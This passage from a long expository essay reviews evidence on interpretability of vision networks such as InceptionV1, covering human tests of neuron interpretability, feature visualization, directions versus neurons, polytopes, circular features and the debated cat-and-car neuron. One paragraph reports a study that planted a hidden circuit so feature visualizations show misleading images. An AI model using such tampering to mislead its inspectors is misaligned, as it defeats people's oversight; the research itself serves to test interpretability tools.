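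Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They selected 84 neurons at random from each of nine networks, including InceptionV1, and collected more than 130,000 responses. With real photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, although some were much larger or were trained on far more data.

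These results support the claim that many neurons respond to something people can recognize, at least when they respond strongly. They are weaker evidence about the rest of a neuron's behavior, because the standard test uses the photographs with the most extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder for two ResNet-50 networks by taking the more strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were real photographs, and almost to chance when they were feature visualizations. The distribution of activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak that might have indicated a second kind of response. So people who recognize what activates a neuron most may still be poor at predicting which images activate it strongly but less extremely.

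The test itself also has a problem, because people can sometimes choose correctly by working out what a neuron does *not* respond to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, checked this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the neuron. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. With the original examples, the ResNet-50 had scored higher, 83% against 80%, but its margin over its baseline was smaller than the vision transformer's.

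Colin and colleagues did not run this control on InceptionV1, so nobody can simply subtract ten points from the earlier scores, but a score of 80% probably still overstates how well people understand a neuron. In the same study, people described features that sparse autoencoders had found in six image networks, and rated their confidence. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but those features ranked last both for how well people could predict where in an image they would activate and for how closely people's descriptions agreed. Feeling sure of an interpretation is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, even for researchers, though thousands of hours of practice may well make them better at interpreting neurons.

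### How reliable are feature visualizations?

The essay's case relies on feature visualization, which is supposed to separate causes from coincidences. In the Tübingen group's experiments, however, ordinary photographs helped people more than feature visualizations did. This may be partly because the test questions were also photographs.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested causes more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, covering a different part of each copy with a square. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to say which copy still activated the neuron more. If feature visualizations show what causes a neuron to respond, they should help people see which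 part of the photograph matters.

The visualizations helped only a little. Accuracy was 67% with them, 66% to 67% with photographs and other kinds of examples, and 60% with no examples. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have given about 63%. The two researchers who designed the experiment did only slightly better than the crowd workers. The result means that people struggle to use any causal information in the visualizations, at least for this purpose. It does not mean that the visualizations contain none, because, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out, a large square is a crude way to test a precise explanation. A later experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used neurons from the output layer and found no significant difference between people who saw visualizations of the kind used in "Zoom In" and people who saw none.

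*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network can be altered so that its feature visualizations mislead. The researchers added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from the artificial images that arise during feature visualization. One altered neuron responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualization showed a donut. They also made visualizations show the Mona Lisa. When they altered the visualizations of the whole final layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

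A second experiment is more relevant because it used a network that nobody had tampered with, as "Zoom In" did. Geirhos and colleagues took neurons in the final layer of the normal InceptionV1, where each neuron stands for a known class, and compared how the earlier layers responded to visualizations and to photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a "cat" visualization were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for unrelated photographs were. The similarity rose only in the last third. A visualization can therefore activate the right neuron while producing largely different activations in earlier layers than real images do.

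Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about a neuron, the images that activate it most and least cannot guarantee correct predictions of its response to any other image. Visualizations may still be informative in practice, since the proof only rules out guarantees. They recommend using visualizations to find ideas but not to confirm them, and always combining visualizations with other methods.

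This criticism mostly doesn't affect the evidence for curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues tested the final layer, whereas curve detectors are much closer to the input, and the drawings and the handwritten circuit do not depend on feature visualization. The criticism applies more to the dog head detector, because Olah and colleagues rely on feature visualization to show that the neuron responds to dog heads and not just to something that appears alongside them.

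Newer methods try to produce more realistic images. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue that existing visualizations often contain repetitive patterns and artifacts, especially for modern networks. Their method produces an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real photographs, with more weight on the activations that matter to the neuron. It does this instead of searching for the image that activates the neuron most. People found the results easier to understand. But the more realistic images are weaker evidence for the argument in "Zoom In", since some of what they show may not be there because it made the neuron respond more.

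### Can the claim be proved wrong?

Seven months after the essay appeared, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, citing work by Olah and colleagues among their examples. In their view, such pictures encourage people to assume that an image shows how a neuron generally behaves, that the neuron has a clearly defined job, and that the neuron is typical of the whole network.

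To show how to improve a hypothesis, they started with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN stands for deep neural network). They considered this very weak, because "foundation" is so vague that no result could contradict it. The first claim of "Zoom In" is close to this hypothesis, and its word "fundamental" is open to the same criticism. Finding neurons that respond to a feature is also weak evidence on its own, because such neurons could exist without mattering to the network.

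The seven arguments in "Zoom In" are about what curve detectors respond to and how they connect to other neurons. None of them tests how much the network's final output depends on these detectors. If individual curve neurons are necessary for the network to be as accurate as possible, silencing them should make it worse at recognizing round objects, and the loss should be greater for neurons that respond more selectively to curves. If the network relies more on curve directions that combine several neurons, removing those directions should do more damage than silencing single neurons.

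In a separate study, Leavitt and Morcos found some evidence that selective neurons may not matter much. They trained networks with a penalty for neurons that respond to some classes much more than others. The networks managed with few such neurons, and reducing this selectivity sometimes improved their performance. But these experiments, like the earlier ones by Morcos and colleagues, measured selectivity for whole classes. The results are a good reason to test whether curve detectors matter, but they aren't evidence that curve detectors don't.

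In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues write that interpretability research is commonly judged by benchmarks that score a method or by studies of whether it helps users. They prefer to study a network as a natural scientist would study an organism, making claims about it that could turn out to be false. They argue that claims about small circuits meet this standard because researchers can test them by editing the weights, but each such claim covers only a tiny part of the network.

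This answer works well for curve detectors, and the handwritten circuit tested a prediction that could have failed. It works less well for the claim that features are fundamental, because no single circuit can show what is typical of a whole network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives a similarly mixed assessment of the field, finding that researchers who study causes and mechanisms now state falsifiable hypotheses more often, but rating most of these hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. A stronger test would need a stable unit, predictable effects and a clear definition of failure.

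Neurons may also be meaningful without being the best units to study. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their experiments assumed each feature had its own neuron. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human participants with an automatic measure of how similar the images that most strongly activate a neuron are to each other. In early layers, this measure agreed moderately well with people's choices. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images, directions that combined several neurons scored higher on average than the neurons themselves.

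## Why the essay speaks of directions and not only neurons

Almost all the evidence in "Zoom In" concerns single neurons, but its first claim is about directions. Olah and colleagues write that it is often most helpful to talk about individual neurons, but that combinations of neurons can be more useful, especially when neurons are polysemantic. They hedge their statement about the typical neuron the same way, adding "or in some cases, other directions" in parentheses.

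### The arithmetic of directions

At each position of an image, a layer with n neurons produces an activation vector a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ). A direction v is a list of n weights, one per neuron, usually scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The value of the feature is the dot product of the two:

v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

Geometrically, this measures how far the activation vector extends along v. A single neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 for that neuron and 0 for the others, so (0, 1, 0, …, 0) gives a₂. Mathematicians call these directions basis vectors, hence the term "neuron basis".

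Tracing circuits also requires a weight between any two directions in adjacent layers. Let W be the table of ordinary weights, where Wᵢⱼ connects neuron i in the earlier layer to neuron j in the later one. Following the essay's glossary, the weight from direction u to direction v is

u W vᵀ = the sum of uᵢWᵢⱼvⱼ over all pairs of neurons

If both directions are single neurons, only one term remains, and the formula gives the ordinary weight between them. The formula describes the later layer's totals before ReLU.

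Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, x along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and y along (1, −1)/√2. If x is 3 and y is 1, the activations are:

- first neuron: (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83
- second neuron: (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41

The dot products recover both features exactly, since (2.83 + 1.41)/√2 = 3 and (2.83 − 1.41)/√2 = 1.

If x were wheels and y were floppy ears, both would raise the first neuron's activation, so it would look polysemantic to a researcher who examined only individual neurons. Yet the layer has only as many features as neurons, so mixed neurons are not enough to show that a network has more features than neurons. A later neuron with a weight of 1 from each of these two neurons would still respond to wheels alone, because its weight is 1.41 from x and 0 from y.

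In this example x and y are at right angles, so a feature can be stored and read along the same direction. Suppose a layer instead stores one feature along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1)/√2. Reading along (1, 0) would then pick up some of the second feature too. Reading along (1, −1) avoids this, because its dot product with the second feature's direction is zero, but (1, −1) is 45 degrees away from the direction that stores the first feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the storing and reading directions can be almost at right angles, unless both vectors have lengths close to 1. A feature can therefore have two directions, one for storing and one for reading. The glossary defines a feature as a function of the input, which fits the reading direction better.

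### Why neurons may still be special

In a purely linear network, individual neurons would have no special status. An engineer could rotate a layer's activations by any angle and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation, and the network would behave the same. Word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, can be rotated in the same way. Researchers can subtract "man" from "king", add "woman" and arrive near "queen", but the individual numbers in the lists are unlikely to mean anything.

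ReLU changes this because it acts on each neuron separately. In the two-neuron example, if x is 1 and y is 3, the neurons' totals before ReLU are 2.83 and −1.41. ReLU replaces the second with zero, so the dot products give 2 for both features instead of 1 and 3. If x and y each had their own neuron, the values 1 and 3 would pass through unchanged.

Training therefore favors lining up independent features with neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "privileged basis" hypothesis and credits it to Elhage and colleagues. This alignment isn't guaranteed, because a network could keep mixed features intact if their values stayed within the right range, as they do in the first version of the example, with x at 3 and y at 1.

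### Random directions against neurons

Researchers already disagreed about whether neurons are special when "Zoom In" appeared. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had concluded in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they are not. The team took images that a network had not seen in training and picked out the ones that most activated a given neuron. They did the same for random directions in the same layer and compared the two sets by eye. They used a small network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, an influential early image classifier.

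The images that most strongly activated single neurons looked meaningful, and so did those that most strongly activated random directions. One neuron in the digit network seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues inferred that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations and not to individual neurons. But they gave no score or count, and they looked only at the images with the strongest activations. They acknowledged that this kind of analysis does not explain how a network behaves on other inputs.

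In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the visual comparison with an automatic score. They assembled images labeled for 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels marked the exact pixels. For each neuron, they kept the areas where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared these with the labeled areas for every concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

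They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, replacing them with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. The weights in each direction are typically around 1/16 in size, so no single neuron dominates. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations did less damage. The rotated layer contained the same information, since later layers could undo the rotation.

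Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed this in the longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of concepts fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a scene network, which raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it. So the network can classify almost as well when its neurons are less interpretable.

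The longer version also suggests why the two groups disagreed. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most activated a random direction looked highly consistent, but the direction scored worse than the best neuron across the whole dataset. Szegedy and colleagues had looked only at the top images, where the difference is hardest to see. *Feature Visualization*, which shares two authors with "Zoom In", describes experience broadly consistent with both results. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

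The rotation experiment is the better evidence, and it supports the essay's practice of starting with neurons. It does not show that neurons are the best directions, because it compared them with random ones, and a random direction is as likely as a neuron to miss a feature that lies along (1, 1)/√2. The score is also lenient, since a threshold of 0.04 allows very loose matches. And because each neuron gets only its best label, a neuron that responds to two unrelated things can still count as a detector.

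How well neurons line up with concepts also depends on how engineers build and train the network. Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's activations during training, made an AlexNet's neurons significantly less interpretable while slightly improving its accuracy. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its features away from the neurons. According to Black and colleagues, the original InceptionV1 had no batch normalization, although a widely used later version does. The essay may therefore have studied a network whose neurons line up with concepts unusually well. However, ResNets, which do use batch normalization, had detectors for more concepts than any of the other four designs Zhou and colleagues compared, including GoogLeNet (InceptionV1).

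### The polytope objection

If a feature is a direction, a larger activation along it should mean more of the same thing. Black and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1 by multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number, which changes their strength but not their direction. As they scaled up the activations, the network's classification eventually changed. For example, it began to classify a photograph of a cougar as a cheetah.

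Scaling a layer's input can change the direction of its activation vector. For example, two neurons in the next layer might both have a weight of 1 from the same input, but one has a constant of 0 and the other a constant of −2. An input of 1 gives activations of 1 and 0, while an input of 4 gives 4 and 2, which is a different direction. The constants make this possible because they let scaling switch neurons on or off, as it does with the second neuron here. Without them, ReLU would pass the scaling on unchanged, because max(0, cz) equals c × max(0, z) for any positive c.

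Black and colleagues therefore propose a different unit, the polytope. Each ReLU neuron divides the space of possible inputs into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. Together, many neurons cut the space into a huge number of flat-sided regions, which are the polytopes. Within one polytope, every neuron stays on or stays off, so the network reduces to a single set of weights and constants. A step along a given direction then always has the same effect, so the researchers expect directions to keep their meaning within a polytope, although the same direction may mean something else in another. In this account, a feature is a group of neighboring polytopes that the network treats similarly.

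This led to three predictions. The first was that a direction with several meanings passes through several regions, each with a single meaning. The researchers grouped similar activations in InceptionV1 and in GPT-2, a language model, and most groups had a single recognizable theme, such as one type of animal or strings of DNA. In GPT-2, grouping inputs only by which neurons were on or off also produced meaningful groups. But the same experiments produced evidence for directions. In both networks, the directions the researchers found with non-negative matrix factorization seemed largely to keep one meaning each across many polytopes.

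The second prediction was that polytope boundaries are denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This was true in the trained network but not in an untrained one. The difference was small but grew in later layers. The third prediction was that a direction changes its meaning where it crosses many boundaries, and the results for it were mixed. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the normal activation and zero, but the network's answer also changed at very high activations, where there were few boundaries.

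The experiments are good evidence that a direction keeps a stable meaning only within a limited range, but weaker evidence that polytopes should replace directions. The cougar became another big cat rather than something unrelated, which Black and colleagues count in favor of directions. They also concede that some directions have a clear meaning, and they are not sure the polytope view is worth the added complexity. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and nobody had shown how to use them to break a network into parts that people can understand separately. Directions may be good enough for describing how a network handles ordinary photographs, which rarely push activations far outside their usual range.

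### Features that need more than one dimension

Scaling tests whether a direction keeps its meaning. A different objection is that some features need more than one direction. The best-known example is the circle that represents the days of the week in language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues studied it in detail in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024).

If the days are evenly spaced around a circle, a direction that points at Monday gives these values:

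| Day | Value along the Monday direction |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along this direction. A slightly different direction could give every day its own value, but it would still be awkward for calendar arithmetic, because moving forward two days rotates the circle, and the new value along any one direction depends on the old values along two directions.

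Engels and colleagues give a rule for when a two-dimensional feature, such as a circle, can be treated as two ordinary features that happen to occur together. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that never occur together. Weekdays on a circle fit neither case, because the two coordinates always occur together and knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

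The researchers found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2 by grouping directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned. To test whether models use such circles, they asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it.

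For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything else in that layer to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations with those for the other day. This shows that the circle can carry the information about the day by itself, though the model may normally use other information too. In Mistral 7B, phrases like "very late on Monday" lay closer to the following day, as we would expect if the circle represented continuous time.

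Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret, and could not say whether this was because such features are rare or because their method missed them. More recent papers describe further cases. The usual term is "manifold", meaning a smooth curve or surface:

- *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports curved representations for quantities such as temperature. When its authors (2026) moved a model's activations along such a curve, its descriptions of the temperature changed smoothly.
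- In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the direction that best reads out a quantity rotates as the quantity changes, so no single direction works for the whole range.
- *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model keeps count of characters in order to decide where to break a line. The count is one number, but the model represents it as a rippling curve in several dimensions. The ripples keep nearby counts distinguishable without using too many dimensions.

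These results come from language models, but the curve detectors in InceptionV1 may have a similar structure. The orientation of a curve is circular, like the days of the week, so the activations of the whole family should trace a closed loop as a curve rotates. Olah and colleagues describe the family as a set of separate features, and that description works well. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* notes that separate features and a continuous manifold can sometimes be equivalent descriptions. Directions can therefore still be useful for describing a curved representation. But the loop is evidence against treating each direction as a basic unit, because it can be divided into 7 features or 70, with no obvious reason to choose either.

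### Whether the hedge protects the claim

Speaking of directions makes the claim safer in one respect, because a polysemantic neuron no longer refutes it. All the evidence for meaningful neurons still supports the claim, since every neuron is a direction. The precaution is reasonable. The two-neuron example shows that features can be perfectly clean even when every neuron responds to more than one of them.

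The precaution also makes the claim much harder to refute, because nobody can check infinitely many directions. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* acknowledged having "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" and not knowing whether any were particularly meaningful. "Zoom In" did not solve this problem, and its seven arguments about curve detectors all concern neurons.

Exact recovery of the activations does not show which directions are the real features, either. In the two-neuron example, the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) give values of 3.11 and 0.57 instead of the 3 and 1 given by x and y. A researcher could reconstruct both neurons' activations perfectly from either pair of values.

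The claim becomes testable if it requires features to combine by addition and scaling, as Olah stressed in the 2024 note for Anthropic. If representations turned out not to be linear in this sense, Olah wrote, it would be "back to the drawing board". The weekday circles in GPT-2 fit the scaling requirement fairly well, since Engels and colleagues found that the circles' radius varies with intensity, which makes the full shape more like a cone. The scaling experiments in InceptionV1 are more of a problem, although they pushed activations beyond their normal range.

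In the discussion under the post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith treated the weekday circles as evidence against independent one-dimensional features. Smith added that people often rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, which makes it harder to disprove. This is a fair criticism of widening the definition from one-dimensional to multidimensional features.

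For language models, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strongest version of the idea that features are directions, in which every feature is a separate linear direction, is "almost certainly false". It also finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some interpretable features well over a useful range. This evidence justifies looking for directions but doesn't show that they are fundamental. A stricter test would be to choose the directions by a fixed rule before interpreting them, then check whether they predict the effects of editing the network better than its neurons do.

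## Polysemantic neurons and the cat-and-car example

Olah and colleagues described features as directions partly because some neurons in InceptionV1 seemed to be polysemantic. Their example is neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Olah and colleagues rejected a suggestion they expected from readers, that cats and cars might have something in common. Feature visualization showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, "not some subtle shared feature". The optimization procedure adds only what raises a neuron's activation, so whiskers and shiny metal should each raise it. Because the two look nothing alike, Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron responds to them separately.

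For details, "Zoom In" refers readers to the 2017 article "Feature Visualization", which describes adding a reward for variety to the procedure that generates the images. The resulting images showed cats, foxes and cars. The same technique had helped to explain unit 143 of mixed4a, because fur appeared in all of its images and eyes in only some. Nobody saw a common element in the images for 4e:55.

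Olah and colleagues suspected that polysemantic neurons form because a network can save neurons by packing in extra features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes, including features that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons, as in the earlier two-neuron example.

### When two cases count as unrelated

In the glossary of "Zoom In", a feature is "multifaceted" if it responds to several cases, and "polysemantic" only if those cases are unrelated. The pose-invariant dog head neuron is multifaceted but not polysemantic. Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds it. Over three layers, two mirrored pathways detect dog heads facing left and right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons take input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning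 over cases".

The same description could fit 4e:55, if it takes input from one pathway for cats and another for cars. The obvious difference is that English has a phrase for "dog head" and none for "cat face, cat leg or car front", but researchers need a way to decide which cases belong together that doesn't depend on English.

One way to decide whether a neuron is polysemantic is to ask whether the same mechanism produces both responses. *Curve detectors* (2020) treats weak responses to edges and angles as "a natural extension of the algorithm" for detecting curves, not as a second function. This test works well for curves, but applied strictly it would classify the dog head neuron as polysemantic, because left-facing and right-facing heads have separate pathways.

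Another option is to ask what the neuron contributes to later layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a language model neuron that contributes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The dog head neuron also clearly makes a single contribution, since later layers can use a head facing either way as evidence for a dog. For 4e:55, the answer depends on whether the next layer uses the neuron as evidence for a shape or for particular objects.

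Cammarata thinks that what counts as one thing matters little compared with "why things share a neuron in the first place". The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a pattern called recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out from one thing it detects to related things. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, even though "do it yourself" does not contain "iy".

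This is a much looser standard than a shared property, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two concepts. Researchers can still test it by checking whether the concepts in between also activate the neuron, and whether they appeared in the expected order during training. Cammarata reports that the pattern has held in every case examined.

### The 25-connection argument

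Polysemantic neurons threaten the essay's method because they make weights hard to read. A weight from wheels to cars is easy to interpret if both neurons are pure, but suppose that each has five unrelated meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that the link between them is then effectively 25 connections, one for each pairing of an earlier meaning with a later one, and that researchers can't consider these individually. (This number has nothing to do with the 25 weights in a five-by-five convolution.)

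All 25 pairings share the same weight. A weight of 0.5 applies from wheels to cars and also from whiskers to cars, even if only the wheels are useful and other neurons have to cancel out the whiskers. The weight alone does not show which pairing is useful. Editing it changes all 25 at once, which spoils the test Olah and colleagues propose for whether someone understands a circuit. The number of combinations of meanings also grows with depth, from 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 on a path through three such neurons to 15,625 on a path through six.

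These counts are a worst case. Many pairings may never matter, and in a photograph of a cat with no car in it, only the cat meanings are active. Olah and colleagues accept that researchers can still describe each case separately and reason about the circuits "to some extent". The count also depends on how people group the cases. A researcher can treat both of the dog head neuron's cases as "dog head" and read its outgoing weights normally. If a shared property explains 4e:55, its three cases would also count as one.

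Olah and colleagues write that networks "often" contain polysemantic neurons, but they don't say how often. Cammarata has since written that when researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, almost none of its neurons were easily interpretable. This fits poorly with the statement in "Zoom In" that the typical neuron is understandable, although that statement is about the whole network, not just the last layer.

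### Two hoped-for remedies

Olah and colleagues hoped to solve the problem either by "unfolding" a network, so that each polysemantic neuron becomes several pure features, or by training networks that have no polysemantic neurons.

"Zoom In" does not explain how unfolding would work. The simplest version would replace 4e:55 with one neuron for cats and one for cars, and give both the original's outgoing weights. Suppose the original neuron has a constant of −1 and a photograph of a cat contributes 3 to its total, so it outputs 2. If the two replacements also have constants of −1, the cat neuron outputs 2 and the car neuron outputs 0, so nothing changes. But if the photograph also has a car that contributes 3, the original outputs 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, while the replacements together output 2 + 2 = 4. This version is exact only when cats and cars don't appear together.

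Later researchers developed more practical versions. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) split a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons by finding the circuit behind each of its meanings. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, keep the neuron whole but group the circuits behind it into "modes". The most popular approach has been to train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a whole layer.

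For the other remedy, Olah and colleagues point to research on disentangled representations, which aims to make networks represent different factors separately. They note that this research tends to focus on known factors in networks that generate images, but nobody has a list of the factors InceptionV1 uses. Cammarata now reports that ordinary improvements in network design have had much the same effect by accident.

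Unfolding also assumes that the cases are separate. If 4e:55 detects a single shape, splitting it would produce one neuron for that shape on cats and another for the same shape on cars. Each would be easy to name, but the split would hide what the network computes.

### The V-shape reading

In October 2026 Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for the cat-and-car neuron, which the essay calls the most famous example of its kind. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes the new reading, in which the neuron responds to V-shaped outlines, such as the pointed face of a fox, a burst of flame, the pointed front of a car, or jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, including round faces, balls and wheels, inhibit it.

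On this account, feature visualization caused the mistake. The procedure takes shortcuts to reach the highest possible activation, and ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur end up in the visualizations. Researchers then mistook these details for what the neuron detects. According to 高, Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure to stay closer to the way real images activate the network. They also studied what inhibits the neuron most, as a check on what excites it.

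This explanation is plausible. Whiskers could appear in a visualization even if the neuron mainly responds to something else, because they raise the activation slightly or because they form lines that meet at a point. Geirhos and colleagues had also shown that visualizations can produce very different activations in earlier layers than photographs do. But the new method has its own weakness, because the closer a visualization stays to real photographs, the more it may include things that merely accompany what activates the neuron.

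The inhibiting images are harder to interpret. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) reports that in InceptionV1, the images that most excite a neuron often have no visual relationship to those that most inhibit it, especially in later layers. A clear opposition between pointed and round shapes would therefore be unusual for a neuron in mixed4e and, if confirmed, fairly good evidence for the V-shape reading. But ReLU sets negative values to zero, so later layers receive the same signal from a ball as from anything else that fails to activate the neuron. The round shapes may help explain how the neuron computes its response, but they don't show what information it passes to later layers.

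The flames and water jets are better evidence. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory explainer, describes a test for whether a neuron represents a shared property. If a neuron that responds to cats and cars represents "sleekness", then other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should activate it too. The explainer reports that researchers tried this on neurons like the cat-and-car neuron and found that only cats and cars activated them. Strong responses to flames would contradict that finding. Foxes are much weaker evidence because they look like cats and the 2017 article had already found them.

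高's examples do not include cat legs. A pair of legs can form a V, usually an upside-down one, but they can also be parallel. If furry legs activate 4e:55 whatever shape they make, then the neuron has at least two meanings, even if the V explains its response to faces and cars.

### Missing a common property, or inventing one

The objects that activate a neuron may share a property that researchers can't see. Olah and colleagues had reason to be careful about this, because high-low frequency detectors had confused them until they found a simple explanation. They write that neurons that seem mysterious at first usually turn out to be doing something natural. They decided that 4e:55 was an exception, but their evidence was mainly that the visualizations showed different objects.

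The opposite mistake is just as easy, because people can find a property common to any set of things if they let it be vague enough. The physicist Satosi Watanabe made a version of this point in 1969 with the ugly duckling theorem. Suppose there are four images, of a cat face, a car front, a flame and a ball. A property is either true or false of each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. Four of these patterns include both the cat face and the car front, and the same is true of every other pair, such as the cat face and the ball. Counting shared properties therefore can't show that cats are more like cars than like balls unless someone first decides which properties matter.

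"V-shaped" is more specific than "has edges", but it is still quite loose. Most photographs contain lines that meet at an angle, so someone who expects a V will probably find one. A cat's face narrows towards the chin but is also fairly round, so it could count for or against the theory. The V shape is a good explanation only if it predicts which images will *not* activate the neuron, and researchers should define it before they look at the activations.

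### An experiment that could decide

The two readings make different predictions about V shapes without cats or cars, and about cats and cars without V shapes:

| Image | If the neuron detects cats and cars separately | If it detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| A drawn V with no cat or car content | Weak response | Strong response |
| A V-shaped flame or jet of water | Weak response | Strong response |
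| A cat face with a rounded outline | Strong response | Weak response |
| A car front with no V shape | Strong response | Weak response |
| Parallel furry cat legs | Strong response | Weak response |

A weak response to a drawing of a bare V might not rule out the V-shape reading, because a neuron in mixed4e might need more realistic input than curve detectors, which are in an early layer and respond to simple lines. A better experiment would vary shape and content independently, as Geirhos and colleagues did with their image of a cat with elephant skin. Researchers could make V-shaped and round images, each with cat parts, car parts or neither. If the V-shape reading is right, the activation should depend mainly on the shape. Researchers could also gradually widen the V into a U and see whether the response fades.

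The result could well be mixed. A neuron might respond moderately to any V and much more strongly to one with whiskers, in which case neither reading would be quite right.

An easier test would be to repeat what Cammarata did for curve detector 379, by sampling photographs from every range of activation and sorting them without seeing the activations. The most important result would be the number of strongly activating photographs that have a V shape but no cat, fox or car. A few photographs of flames would not be enough if nearly all the others showed animals and cars.

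The weights could help too. Dreyer and colleagues' method might show whether the same earlier neurons drive the neuron's responses to cats and to cars. If neurons for slanted lines drive both, that would support the V-shape reading. Separate inputs for whiskers and windshields would count against it, but they would not prove that the two responses are unrelated, because the dog head neuron also combines separate pathways.

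Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on 4e:55. Neither adjusted visualizations nor a comparison of exciting and inhibiting images separates shape from content in this way.

Critics have mostly responded to Cammarata's broader optimism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three replies, none about this neuron. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. In a later reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measures how many neurons 23 language models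 need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. All of these critics could be right about language models even if 4e:55 does detect a V.

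## The car feature spread over dog neurons, and the word superposition

The cat-and-car neuron suggests that a neuron can respond to unrelated things, but it doesn't show how such a mixture forms. Olah and colleagues thought they had seen a mixture forming elsewhere in InceptionV1, between a neuron that detects cars and the next layer.

The car neuron in mixed4c responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The grids of weights show this arrangement directly.

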